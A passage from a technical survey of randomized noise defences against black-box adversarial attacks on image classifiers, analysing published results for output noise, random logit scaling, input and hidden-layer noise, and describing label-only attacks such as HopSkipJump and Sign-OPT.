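As before, the logarithm and the division by $\mu$ magnify signal and noise equally, so neither appears in the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). The sign-flip probability is $\Phi(-\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}})$. On their CIFAR-10 network, where $\Delta p$ averaged 0.0002, noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ gives a ratio of 0.0002 and a flip probability of 49.4%.

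Their formula for the query count treats the attack as a walk along the path it would have taken without noise. Each step now has a random length and can go backwards. Measured in noiseless steps, the distance covered after $n$ steps has mean $n$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{n/\mathrm{SNR}}$. Suppose the attack needs $N_0$ steps without noise, and the attacker accepts a probability $\epsilon$ of falling short. Solving for $n$ and dividing by $N_0$ gives the factor by which the number of steps, and so of queries, goes up:

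$$R = \frac{1}{4}\left(\sqrt{K^2 + 4} + K\right)^2, \qquad K = \frac{|\Phi^{-1}(\epsilon)|}{\sqrt{N_0\,\mathrm{SNR}}}$$

This is Theorem 2 of the paper, rewritten in terms of $N_0$. (The paper gives the noise in the step length a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}}$, which would mean that a cleaner signal is noisier, but its final formula uses the right value.)

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.01$, Aithal and Li get $R \approx 5{,}000$ for the CIFAR-10 network and about 90 billion for Inception v3. They multiply these factors by the query counts of real attacks and conclude that an attacker could need as many as $10^{15}$ queries. But the constants they chose imply that the attack takes only five steps without noise ($N_0 = 5$). When the signal is weak, the total number of steps with noise is about $\Phi^{-1}(\epsilon)^2/\mathrm{SNR}$ regardless of $N_0$, so $R$ is inversely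 proportional to $N_0$, although Aithal and Li say that $R$ isn't very sensitive to these constants. In the CIFAR-10 case the total is about 27,000 steps, so for an attack that needs 200 steps without noise, $R$ is about 137 instead of 5,000. The estimate also uses $\Delta p$ from ordinary images, where the target class has almost no probability. The differences should grow as the attack raises that probability.

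The experiments still show a strong effect. These are success rates for targeted attacks:

| $\sigma$ | NES, ImageNet | SimBA, CIFAR-10 | ZOO, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| 0.000001 | 80% | 96% | 21% |
| 0.00001 | 58% | 91% | 14% |
| 0.0001 | 20% | 44% | 12% |
| 0.001 | 12% | 21% | 14% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 12% | 10% |

Aithal and Li treat 10% as the floor for CIFAR-10 because that is the accuracy of random guessing among ten classes. ZOO is the first to fail as the noise increases, as expected from its tiny single-component probe. SimBA makes larger changes and tolerates about a thousand times as much noise. At $\sigma = 0.01$, NES did worse here than in the experiment by Khan and colleagues (2% compared with 73%). The comparison is rough because the set-ups differ in several ways, but part of the gap may be explained by the fact that a targeted attack has to start from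 a class whose probability is almost flat.

### Noise only near the boundary

Most honest images get a confident answer, whereas an attack has to pass through a region where the classifier is unsure. Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, therefore add noise only to uncertain answers:

$$\text{returned scores} = \begin{cases} p(x) & \text{if } \max_k p_k(x) > \theta \\ p(x) + e & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

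They describe this as adding noise to the logits, but their formula adds it to the softmax outputs, and the defence clips the noisy values to between 0 and 1. The usual setting is $\sigma = 0.1$, with a threshold $\theta$ of 0.3 for ImageNet and 0.5 or 0.7 for the ten-class datasets.

With $\theta = 0.3$, the ImageNet networks lost between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. With $\theta$ above 0.6 they lost nearly 5, which agrees with the earlier estimate for noise on every answer. To justify the threshold, the paper argues that a thousand-class network is almost always wrong when the true class has a probability below 0.32. That figure assumes that the runner-up gets about half of the remaining probability, so the true class ranks first only if it has more than a third. But an image with 0.3 for the true class and 0.01 for each of many others would be classified correctly. The measured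 loss of about one point is better evidence that the threshold does little harm to accuracy.

Against targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet images, the defence with $\theta = 0.3$ cut the success of NES from 100% to 8% and that of SimBA from 96.5% to 2%. The lower threshold of 0.1 left NES at 69%. Untargeted attacks were harder to stop:

| Untargeted attack, ImageNet | No defence | $\theta = 0.3$ | $\theta = 0.4$ |
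|---|---|---|---|
| AutoZOOM | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Square | 100% | 38% | 30% |
| SimBA | 100% | 96% | 0% |

An untargeted attack might get through because an image can reach the boundary between two classes while its top score is still above 0.3, where the attacker gets exact answers. An image with a probability of 0.45 for each of two classes, for example, lies exactly on the boundary between them. A targeted attack is more likely to pass through a region where every class scores low, because the true class's score has to fall a long way before an unrelated target's can rise. SimBA's jump from 96% to 0% between two nearby thresholds suggests that its path stayed mostly just above 0.3. Even with a well-chosen threshold, the attacker gets noise-free differences as long as the classifier remains confident.

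### Multiplying the logits by a random factor

A defender can also add noise to the scores before the softmax, called logits. Khan and colleagues found that this protected better than adding noise to the probabilities. If each logit gets independent noise, the log-probability gap between two classes becomes $z_y - z_k + e_y - e_k$. No probability can turn negative and the logarithm causes no bias, but the noise can still change the predicted label.

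Random logit scaling, the defence that Dashtbani and colleagues proposed in July 2026, never changes the predicted label. For each query, the classifier draws a new factor $m$ from a uniform distribution between two positive numbers, usually 0.5 and 10 or 0.5 and 1,000, and multiplies every logit by it. This changes the ratio of any two probabilities from $p_i/p_j$ to $(p_i/p_j)^m$. A ratio above 1 stays above 1, so the classes keep their order and accuracy is unchanged, but the margin changes at every query.

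Take an image whose three classes have logits 6, 4 and 1, and a candidate change that raises the second logit to 4.5. The candidate is better for the attacker because it brings the runner-up closer. Suppose the classifier happens to draw 0.8 for the first query and 3 for the second:

| | True logits | True probability margin | Factor $m$ | Returned probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current image | 6, 4, 1 | 0.757 | 0.8 | 0.654 |
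| Candidate | 6, 4.5, 1 | 0.632 | 3 | 0.978 |

The returned margin rises from 0.654 to 0.978, so a search attack rejects the candidate even though the true logit margin fell from 2 to 1.5. Comparing the scaled logit margins gives the wrong answer whenever the second scaling factor is more than 4/3 times the first, which happens 36% of the time with factors between 0.5 and 10. For two images with almost the same margin, the comparison is wrong almost half the time.

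Relative to the average factor, scaling acts on the logit margin like output noise with a $\sigma$ of 0.52 times the margin. Unlike the error from added noise, the error from scaling is therefore largest for confident answers and shrinks as the attack approaches the boundary, where the 2022 boundary defence switches its noise on.

Dashtbani and colleagues compared scaling with random noise on the logits, using the networks, limits and budgets described earlier, under which all these attacks succeeded on more than 99% of images without a defence:

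| Network and defence | NES | Bandit | Square | SignHunter | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: logit noise | 87.4% | 51.1% | 66.2% | 43.1% | 0.44 |
| Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 79.4% | 25.7% | 59.9% | 18.8% | 0 |
| Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 73.0% | 1.6% | 43.1% | 17.9% | 0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50: logit noise | 78.4% | 82.3% | 87.8% | 76.5% | 2.2 |
| Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 57.8% | 54.2% | 59.6% | 24.5% | 0 |
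| Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 56.9% | 27.5% | 48.5% | 21.4% | 0 |

They credit the logit noise to the boundary defence, but they list only a noise setting of 1 and no confidence threshold, so the comparison is best read as one with plain logit noise. Their success rates also vary between experiments. For Square against scaling from 0.5 to 10 on ResNet-18, they report 59.9% on 1,000 images and 69.3% on all 10,000 test images. Differences of a few points between defences therefore mean little, but most of the gaps in the table are larger than that.

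Raising the top of the range from 10 to 1,000 barely changes the error rate of a single comparison, which goes from 22% to 25% for two images whose logit margins differ by a factor of two. It hurts Square much more because that attack compares every new answer with the lowest margin so far. Once a query has drawn a factor near the minimum of 0.5, a slightly better candidate can get a lower margin only if it draws a similarly small factor. In 10,000 queries, the narrow range produces about 53 factors within 10% of the minimum, while the wide range produces about one in every two such runs. The query counts on ResNet-18 fit this explanation. Square's successes took 735 queries on average with the narrow range and 92 with the wide one, so the attack seems to succeed early or not at all against the wide range.

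NES had the highest success rate, reaching 73% on CIFAR-10 even against the wide range. Some of those successes may have depended little on the estimated gradient. A sign step moves every component, whether or not its sign is right, and because scaling never changes the predicted label, an attacker who reaches a misclassified image by chance finds out at once.

### The cost in calibration

Scaling leaves the label intact, so honest users pay for it in the meaning of the scores. The expected calibration error measures this. It groups predictions by their stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and actual accuracy. Dashtbani and colleagues measured it for ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 test set:

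| Defence | Average calibration error | Average distortion of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0268 | 0 |
| Logit noise | 0.0263 | 0.024 |
| Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0.0401 | 0.022 |
| Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0.0448 | 0.027 |

The distortion is the Euclidean distance between the true and returned probability vectors. Scaling and logit noise cause about the same distortion, but only scaling makes the classifier's confidence systematically misleading.

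This network is wrong on 4.47% of test images, so it would have a calibration error of 0.0447 if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer. The value of 0.0448 is almost the same because factors up to 1,000 make the softmax put practically all the probability on the top class for nearly every query. The operator is then returning little more than the label, which is enough for users who only need the label but almost useless to those who need real probabilities.

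### What scaling leaves unchanged

All the logits in one answer share the same factor, which makes scaling much weaker than independent noise on each logit. The factor multiplies every log-probability gap, so it cancels when the attacker divides one gap by another:

$$\frac{\log p_1' - \log p_2'}{\log p_1' - \log p_3'} = \frac{m(z_1 - z_2)}{m(z_1 - z_3)} = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{z_1 - z_3}$$

In the example, this ratio is 2/5 = 0.4 for the current image and 1.5/5 = 0.3 for the candidate, whatever factors the classifier draws, so the attacker can see from two queries that the candidate is better. The ratio reaches zero exactly where the runner-up ties with the true class, so the attacker could minimize it instead of the margin, and its finite differences would contain no noise. The ratio is an imperfect substitute because it also falls when the third class drops further behind. If the service returns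 the scaled logits, as Dashtbani and colleagues assume in their threat model, the attacker can divide the vector of logits by its norm and recover everything except the overall scale. The adaptive attack in their paper averages repeated answers instead (a later section gives the results), so their success rates don't measure how well scaling would work against an attacker who uses ratios.

An attacker learns less from a service that returns only probabilities. With two classes there is only one gap, so there is no ratio to compute. With more classes, the attacker needs enough digits to take the logarithms. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a probability keeps its full precision only down to about $10^{-38}$, which corresponds to a gap of 87. A true gap of 5 always stays below 87 when multiplied by factors up to 10. With factors up to 1,000, it stays below 87 in only about one query in 60, so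 the attacker has to repeat the query until the classifier draws a small factor. If the service rounds to four decimals, the limit drops to a gap of about 10, and the attacker can no longer compute most of the ratios, even with factors up to 10.

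## Noise added to the input or to hidden layers

Unlike random logit scaling, noise added to the input or to hidden layers can change the predicted label. The risk of this varies from image to image.

Suppose the operator adds fresh Gaussian noise $\eta$, with standard deviation $\nu$, to every number in the input before running the classifier. If the margin is close to linear over such a short distance, the classifier returns

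$$L(x + \eta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i \eta_i$$

The error in the margin then has standard deviation $\nu\lVert g \rVert$, so it depends on the classifier's gradient as well as on $\nu$. In the two-input classifier with $\nu = 0.01$, the noise in $p$ has a standard deviation of 0.0053 at $a = b = 0.5$, where $p$ is 0.62. The standard deviation falls to 0.0004 at $a = 2$, $b = 0$, where $p$ is 0.98, because the softmax is flatter there. The attacker's signal shrinks by the same factor, so the flip rate stays the same, as shown earlier.

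Byun and colleagues measured this error on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images by classifying each one 100 times with $\nu = 0.01$. The standard deviation of the margin, in probabilities, averaged 0.04. The label changes when the error is larger than the margin and has the opposite sign, which mostly happens to images near a decision boundary.

### Small input noise and its cost

Byun and colleagues call their method small noise defence. It needs one extra line of code and no retraining. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-20 from 91.34% to 91.33% at $\nu = 0.001$, 90.57% at 0.01 and 87.56% at 0.02. On ImageNet, it reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.13% to 76.10%, 75.47% and 73.91% at the same noise levels.

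On CIFAR-10, the noise changed 0.2% of labels at $\nu = 0.001$ and 2.1% at 0.01, but accuracy fell by only 0.01 and 0.77 points because some of the changes corrected errors. An image just on the wrong side of a boundary is as likely to cross it as one equally close on the right side, so many of the changes cancel out in the accuracy. In the linear model, the share of changed labels grows in proportion to $\nu$. There is still a net loss in accuracy because correctly classified images become more common with distance from the boundary. This loss grows in proportion to $\nu^2$, so it is tiny for very small noise but rises quickly. Doubling $\nu$ should therefore multiply the loss by four, which roughly fits the measurements. Going from 0.01 to 0.02 multiplied it by 4.9 on CIFAR-10 and 3.4 on ImageNet.

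To test the defence, Byun and colleagues attacked 250 ImageNet images with a Euclidean limit of 5 and a budget of 20,000 queries. SimBA-DCT is the version of SimBA that uses low-frequency wave patterns.

| Defence | Accuracy | SimBA success | SimBA-DCT success | Bandit success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.13% | 74.4% | 95.2% | 98.4% |
| Input noise, $\nu = 0.001$ | 76.10% | 50.4% | 68.4% | 8.4% |
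| Input noise, $\nu = 0.01$ | 75.47% | 10.0% | 10.4% | 16.4% |
| Adversarial training | 57.9% | 27.6% | 36.0% | 52.8% |

SimBA and the Bandit attack failed in different ways. At $\nu = 0.01$, SimBA's final image was on average 0.57 away from the original, compared with 4.02 without a defence. SimBA's changes are at right angles to each other, so this distance grows with the square root of the number it keeps. SimBA therefore kept only about 2% as many changes as it did without the defence. The Bandit attack still moved the image by about 4.7, nearly the limit, but usually in a direction that didn't help.

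Input noise worked less well against the Subspace attack, which takes candidate directions from the gradients of substitute networks that the attacker owns. The attack still succeeded on 61.2% of images at $\nu = 0.01$.

Earlier randomized defences reduced accuracy more. Random resizing and padding, the 2017 method of Xie and colleagues, left the same ResNet-50 with 74.26% accuracy. Three score-based and three label-only attacks succeeded against it 22.5% of the time on average, compared with 10.0% for input noise of 0.01. Random self-ensemble adds noise before every convolutional layer, with a standard deviation of 0.2 at the first and 0.1 at the others, and averages several predictions. Parametric noise injection learns how much noise to add to the weights or activations during adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, these two methods reduced the ResNet-20's accuracy to 83.40% and 85.15%, respectively.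 Qin and colleagues point out that averaging predictions inside the classifier also gives the attacker a less noisy output. Parametric noise injection resisted their attacks much better than random self-ensemble did, but its adversarial training may account for much of that.

### Noise compared with the probe size

Qin and colleagues add the same kind of input noise and call it random noise defence. Their main addition is to relate the noise to the attacker's probe. For a forward difference along a Gaussian direction $u$, the attacker's estimate becomes

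$$\hat g = \frac{L(x + \mu u + \nu v_1) - L(x + \nu v_2)}{\mu}\,u$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the defender's independent Gaussian draws. Both the probe and the noise move the input, so what matters is their ratio $\nu/\mu$ (as it did for the sign-flip probability).

Their Theorem 1 concerns an attacker who takes $N$ descent steps with this estimate. Let $L_{\mu,\nu}$ be the margin after averaging over both the attacker's and the defender's random shifts. Then

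$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla L_{\mu,\nu}(x_t) \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2L_0^{5/2}R^{1/2}d^{3/2}}{\sqrt{N\tau}}\left(\frac{\nu}{\mu} + \frac{\sqrt{2}}{2}\right)$$

Here $L_0$ limits how fast the margin can change with distance, $R$ is the largest Euclidean perturbation the attack may use, and $\tau$ is the largest error the attacker accepts from blurring the margin with their own probe. The left side is the average squared slope of the blurred margin at the points the attack visits. A small value means the blurred margin is nearly flat at most of these points, but the classifier may still classify them correctly.

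The number of steps the attacker needs to guarantee that the average falls below a chosen value is proportional to the square of the last bracket. It is 5.8 times as large at $\nu = \mu$ as without noise, and 229 times as large at $\nu = 10\mu$. Qin and colleagues conclude that the attacker needs many more queries.

The theorem gives an upper bound on the number of steps an attack needs. Proving that noise forces an attack to take more steps would require a lower bound. The upper bound increases with the noise, but an actual attack may finish long before reaching it. The bound also contains a factor of $d^3$, which is about 29 billion for a CIFAR-10 image, whereas NES needed an average of 347 queries against an undefended CIFAR-10 network.

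Even the growth with $\nu/\mu$ may overstate how much the noise hinders the attacker. The square of the bracket grows roughly like the variance of a single estimate. In the linear model, this variance is $1 + 2\nu^2/\mu^2$ times its noise-free value, or 201 times at $\nu = 10\mu$. When an attacker averages a few such estimates and moves by the sign of the result, the progress per step falls only by about the square root of that factor, or 14. The theorem also assumes that the attacker takes shorter steps as the noise grows, while the usual NES attack keeps its step size fixed.

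Qin and colleagues tested noise levels $\nu$ of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 with probe sizes $\mu$ from 0.0001 to 0.05. Each attack could change each input component by at most 0.05 and use up to 10,000 queries. Attacks generally failed more often with smaller probes when $\nu$ was fixed, and more often with more noise when the probe size was fixed at a small value. With $\nu = 0.02$ and $\mu = 0.001$, NES succeeded on 51.6% of CIFAR-10 images and 23.8% of ImageNet images.

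But probes can also be too large. On ImageNet, raising $\mu$ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8% and that of Bandit from 5.0% to 25.7%, because a difference taken over a longer distance approximates the local slope less accurately. In the Square attack, where $\mu$ is the size of the squares, raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 doubled the average number of queries. Qin and colleagues say that earlier work, including that of Byun and colleagues, overestimated how well small noise defends a classifier because it didn't let the attacker choose a larger probe.

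### Training the classifier to tolerate more noise

If training makes the gradient smaller relative to the margin, the operator can raise $\nu$ without causing more wrong labels, and this increases the attacker's flip rate.

Qin and colleagues do this by fine-tuning a trained network for 50 epochs on images with added Gaussian noise, which takes much less compute than adversarial training. The table shows their results for a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10, converted from failure rates to success rates. For each attack, they chose the best probe size and number of repeated queries.

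| Network | $\nu$ | Accuracy | NES | Bandit | SignHunter | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 96.60% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 93.60% | 95.0% | 52.2% | 77.4% | 88.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 0 | 91.72% | 59.3% | 88.4% | 97.3% | 93.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.05 | 92.40% | 48.4% | 15.9% | 59.3% | 62.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 0 | 89.48% | 19.3% | 37.7% | 52.4% | 50.1% |
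| Adversarially trained | 0.05 | 87.40% | 15.8% | 10.9% | 26.3% | 27.0% |

Fine-tuning and noise helped against different attacks. Fine-tuning alone cut NES's success rate to 59.3%, and adding noise lowered it by only another 11 points. Fine-tuning alone hardly weakened Square and SignHunter, but adding noise did. On ImageNet, fine-tuning alone left NES's success rate at 97%, and adding noise of 0.05 reduced it to 57.9%. Accuracy was then 71.15%, compared with 74.90% for the ordinary network.

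Adding noise to an adversarially trained network gave the strongest protection in the table, but that network had lost seven points of accuracy before the operator added any noise.

### Noise in hidden layers

Nguyen and colleagues add noise inside the network, a method they call randomized feature defence. After each layer the operator has selected, the classifier draws fresh Gaussian noise, adds it to that layer's output and passes the sum to the next layer. This requires access to the network's internals but no retraining.

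To choose a layer, they divide each image's margin by the length of the margin's gradient at that layer. Images with a small quotient are misclassified at low noise levels, so the value that 1% of images fall below indicates how much noise the layer tolerates for about one point of accuracy. Multiplying this value by an image's gradient length at the layer shows how much noise will reach its margin. For the same loss of accuracy on a VGG19 network for CIFAR-10, noise added at the first few layers affected the margin about as much as noise added to the input, and noise added at deeper layers affected it more.

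They also added noise with the same $\nu$ to one layer at a time. In a vision transformer, the average gradient length fell from 0.615 at layer 1 to 0.214 at layer 11, and accuracy under the Square attack also fell, from 77.3% to 48.3%. The pattern was weaker in VGG19, where layer 15 had the second-largest gradient of the four layers tested, but adding noise there gave the lowest accuracy under Square. These tests held $\nu$ fixed, so noise at the layers with larger gradients may also have reduced ordinary accuracy more.

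As described earlier, the flip probability depends on $r$, the ratio of the margin's gradient lengths at the noisy layer and at the input, and this ratio rose after one step of an attack. The chain rule narrows down the reason:

$$\nabla_x L = J^{\top}\,\nabla_h L$$

where $J$ contains the slopes of the hidden values with respect to the input. If the step only moved the image out of the softmax's flat region, both gradients would grow by about the same factor and $r$ would stay the same. So $r$ rises because the hidden values that matter to the margin have become harder to control from the input. One plausible cause is that the step uses up the input directions with the most influence on the margin, but Nguyen and colleagues report the rise without deriving it. They also measured only one step, so the ratio may not keep rising throughout an attack.

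The paper's main experiments compare noise in hidden layers with noise in the input at about the same loss of accuracy, which makes the comparison fair. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 ImageNet images that each network still classified correctly after 10,000 queries, when the noise lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. DeiT and ViT are vision transformers.

| Network | Square: input noise | Square: hidden noise | NES: input noise | NES: hidden noise | SignHunter: input noise | SignHunter: hidden noise |
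|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.8 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 40.6 | 47.2 | 49.3 |
| VGG19 | 17.8 | 22.2 | 11.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| DeiT | 66.0 | 69.0 | 67.1 | 65.3 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| ViT | 60.9 | 62.9 | 59.2 | 58.1 | 52.7 | 55.3 |

Without noise, these networks were between 0% and 7.3% accurate under the same attacks. Both defences therefore help a lot, but hidden noise is clearly better only on VGG19. With 1,000 images, chance could explain many of the gaps of two or three points. On ResNet-50, hidden noise did worse against both Square and SignHunter when the allowed loss was one point, although Nguyen and colleagues say it consistently does better against these attacks. The CIFAR-10 results are similar. At a loss of about two points, hidden noise raised VGG19's accuracy under Square from 27.1% to 58.4%, but DeiT's only from 67.6% to 67.9%.

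### The measurements of 2026

Dashtbani and colleagues retested both defences with the same 0.05 limit and query budget as for logit scaling. Without a defence, the four attacks below almost always succeed under these conditions.

| Network and noise | Accuracy lost (points) | NES | Bandit | Square | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: input, 0.01 | 0.78 | 96.31% | 46.64% | 89.84% | 73.72% |
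| Input, 0.02 | 3.44 | 88.42% | 54.92% | 79.02% | 60.27% |
| Hidden layer | 0.64 | 84.90% | 57.48% | 70.94% | 45.12% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16: input, 0.01 | 0.11 | 97.52% | 27.94% | 69.42% | 84.69% |
| Input, 0.02 | 0.51 | 88.80% | 32.39% | 55.06% | 66.31% |
| Hidden layer | 2.99 | 75.31% | 40.83% | 54.35% | 51.69% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50: input, 0.01 | 0.9 | 97.02% | 53.18% | 85.89% | 64.46% |
| Input, 0.02 | 2.1 | 83.75% | 53.34% | 75.45% | 52.18% |
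| Hidden layer | 0.2 | 79.63% | 67.53% | 77.52% | 57.97% |

On the two ResNets, hidden noise lowered accuracy less than input noise of 0.01 did and defended better against every attack except Bandit. On VGG-16, hidden noise lowered accuracy by almost three points and defended about as well against Square as input noise of 0.02, which lowered accuracy by half a point. Nguyen and colleagues found the reverse pattern, with a VGG network gaining most from hidden noise. But Dashtbani and colleagues chose the hidden noise level separately for each network to resist as many attacks as possible, without matching the accuracy loss.

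Hidden noise also left the scores better calibrated than input noise did on ResNet-18. The expected calibration error was 0.0267 with hidden noise, 0.0454 with input noise of 0.02, and 0.0268 with no defense.

Byun and colleagues reported much lower success rates for the same input noise, probably in part because they limited the Euclidean length of the attacker's total change to 5. On a 224 × 224 colour image, noise of 0.01 per component has a length of about 3.9, so the attacker's change could be only slightly longer than the noise. A limit of 0.05 per component allows a length of up to 19.4. When Dashtbani and colleagues switched to the Euclidean limit of 5, the success rate of Square on ImageNet at $\nu = 0.01$ fell from 85.89% to 30.08%. ZO-signSGD was an exception, with a success rate of 96.22% under the Euclidean limit.

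In *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of black-box attacks, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) found that random input noise mainly raised the number of queries and hardly lowered the success rate, while adversarial training did the opposite. The NES results at $\nu = 0.01$ are consistent with this: on ResNet-18, its average query count rose from 347 to 528, and it still almost always succeeded. Square, at the same noise level and on the same model, failed on a tenth of images with a budget of 10,000 queries, even though its successes took only 310 on average. This fits the earlier point that one misleadingly low answer can stall Square's search.

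### Why the Bandit attack suffers more than NES

Without noise, Bandit was a more efficient attack than NES. On ResNet-18, however, adding input noise of 0.01 cuts Bandit's success rate from 100% to 46.64%, while NES still succeeds 96.31% of the time.

Much of the difference probably comes from the distance between the two queries in a pair. Dashtbani and colleagues don't list the probe sizes, but they ran the *BlackboxBench* code, whose settings give NES a probe of 2.55, apparently on a scale of 0 to 255. On that scale, $\mu = 0.01$, the same as $\nu$. The mirrored queries for a CIFAR-10 image are about $2\mu\sqrt{d} = 1.1$ apart, and in the linear model the noise flips 20% of the comparisons.

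Bandit's queries are much closer together. Ilyas and colleagues query the classifier at $x + \beta(v + \delta u)$ and $x + \beta(v - \delta u)$, where $x$ is the image, $v$ is the running guess of the gradient and $u$ is a random direction of length about 1. Both queries contain the shift $\beta v$, so they differ only by $2\beta\delta u$. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) uses $\beta = \delta = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10, which puts the queries only about 0.02 apart (slightly more with tiles). Dashtbani and colleagues also used $\delta = 0.1$. If their $\beta$ was also 0.1, the noise flipped about 49% of the comparisons. Querying such close points does no harm when the classifier's answers are exact, which is why Bandit does so well against an undefended classifier.

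The same reasoning helps explain why NES did much worse in the 2021 experiments. Qin and colleagues' NES succeeded on 51.6% of CIFAR-10 images with $\mu = 0.001$ and $\nu = 0.02$. Dashtbani and colleagues' NES succeeded on 78% to 89%, depending on the network, at the same noise level but with a probe that was apparently ten times as large.

NES and Bandit also differ in how wrong signs affect later steps. In NES, they change from step to step and largely cancel, but Bandit carries its guess forward. A component with the wrong sign keeps moving the wrong way until later measurements correct it, which takes a long time if almost half of those measurements are wrong. When Qin and colleagues used the best probe size for each attack, Bandit still succeeded only 52.2% of the time at $\nu = 0.02$, compared with 95.0% for NES. That suggests a larger probe alone doesn't close the gap, although the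 distance between Bandit's queries also depends on $\delta$, which they don't mention tuning.

Bandit often did better when the defender added more noise. Its success rate rose when Dashtbani and colleagues doubled $\nu$ on each of their three CIFAR-10 networks, and when Byun and colleagues raised $\nu$ from 0.001 to 0.01. Once nearly half of the comparisons are wrong, extra noise can hardly mislead the attacker further, but it makes the classifier more likely to mislabel an image by chance, and such errors can count as successes. Byun and colleagues' main success rate for the Subspace attack at $\nu = 0.01$ included 1.6% of images that the noisy classifier mislabeled before the attack changed them.

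## Attacks that see only the predicted label

An attacker who sees only the predicted class can't measure a slope by subtracting scores. Two nearby images almost always get the same label, so the difference between their labels is zero. The attacker can learn about the gradient from labels only near the decision boundary, where the true class ties with another class. Label-only attacks therefore usually start from an image that the classifier gets wrong, such as the original blended with a lot of random noise. They move this image towards the original while keeping it misclassified, and succeed once its distance from the original falls below the allowed limit.

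### Estimating the gradient at the boundary

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, repeat three steps:

1. Search the line between the misclassified image and the original for the boundary. Query the midpoint, keep the half that contains the change of label, and repeat. This binary search gives a point $x_t$ just on the wrong side.
2. Query $x_t + \delta u_b$ for $B$ random directions $u_b$ of length 1. Let $\phi$ be $+1$ if the answer is a wrong class and $-1$ if it is the true class, and compute
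$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\,u_b$$
3. Move from $x_t$ along $\hat g$, further into the wrong class, and return to step 1.

The average points roughly in the direction that decreases the margin fastest. Each direction has a component perpendicular to the boundary and a component along it. The components along the boundary are random and tend to cancel, while the perpendicular ones add up because $\phi$ reverses every direction that leads back to the true class.

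At the boundary, a label is worth nearly as much as a score. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derive the expected cosine similarity between $\hat g$ and the true direction. For exact labels and $n$ probes it is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{\pi(d-1)}{2n}}}$$

With 100 probes on a CIFAR-10 image, this gives 0.14, compared with 0.18 for 100 exact slopes along random directions. To make up for the missing scores, the attacker needs $\pi/2$ times as many directions, or 57% more. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, HopSkipJump reached a median Euclidean distance of 0.56 after 1,000 queries and 0.21 after 5,000. The older Boundary Attack, which walks randomly along the boundary, was still at 2.34 after 5,000 queries.

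### Measuring the distance to the boundary

Another approach turns the label into a quantity that changes smoothly. For a direction $w$ from the original image $x$, let $D(w)$ be the distance at which the label first changes:

$$D(w) = \min\left\{\lambda > 0 : \text{the label of } x + \lambda\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert} \text{ is not } y\right\}$$

A small change of direction usually changes this distance only a little, as *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) points out, so finite differences work again:

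$$\hat g = \frac{D(w + \mu u) - D(w)}{\mu}\,u$$

The attacker looks for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest. In the two-input classifier, the boundary is the line $2a = b$. From $a = b = 0.5$, the distance to the boundary is 0.25 in direction $(-1, 0)$ and 0.2393 in direction $(-1, 0.1)$. Dividing the change in distance by the step of 0.1 gives a finite difference of $-0.107$, close to the true slope of $-0.125$.

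Measuring each distance, however, takes a binary search of tens of queries, and any error in the measurement gets divided by $\mu$. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) avoids most of these searches by checking only whether the distance shrank. It queries the new direction at the old distance, and if the label there is wrong, the boundary must be closer. In the example, the point 0.25 away in direction $(-1, 0.1)$ has $2a - b = -0.022$, so the classifier gets it wrong and one query gives the sign. Sign-OPT averages many such signs, each multiplied by its direction, takes a step, and then measures the new distance with a binary search. Cheng and colleagues report that it needs 5 to 10 times fewer queries than earlier label-only attacks.

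Newer attacks often don't estimate the gradient. RayS, as Liu and colleagues describe it, searches for a pattern of signs as SignHunter does, but keeps a flip if it shortens the distance to the boundary. ADBA further reduces the number of searches by comparing two candidate patterns at a gradually reduced distance until only one still causes an error. Liu and colleagues' attack, from January 2026, also uses the image's frequencies to choose a better starting pattern without any queries. All these methods still depend on comparing labels close to the boundary.

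### A binary search with one wrong answer

Suppose the original image is at position 0, the misclassified image is at 1, and the boundary is at 0.30. The table shows the interval that remains after each query for an exact search and for two searches that each get one wrong answer.

| Query | No wrong answer | First answer wrong | Second answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
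| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 to 0.313 | 0.5 to 0.563 | 0.188 to 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.281 to 0.313 | 0.5 to 0.531 | 0.219 to 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.297 to 0.313 | 0.5 to 0.516 | 0.234 to 0.25 |

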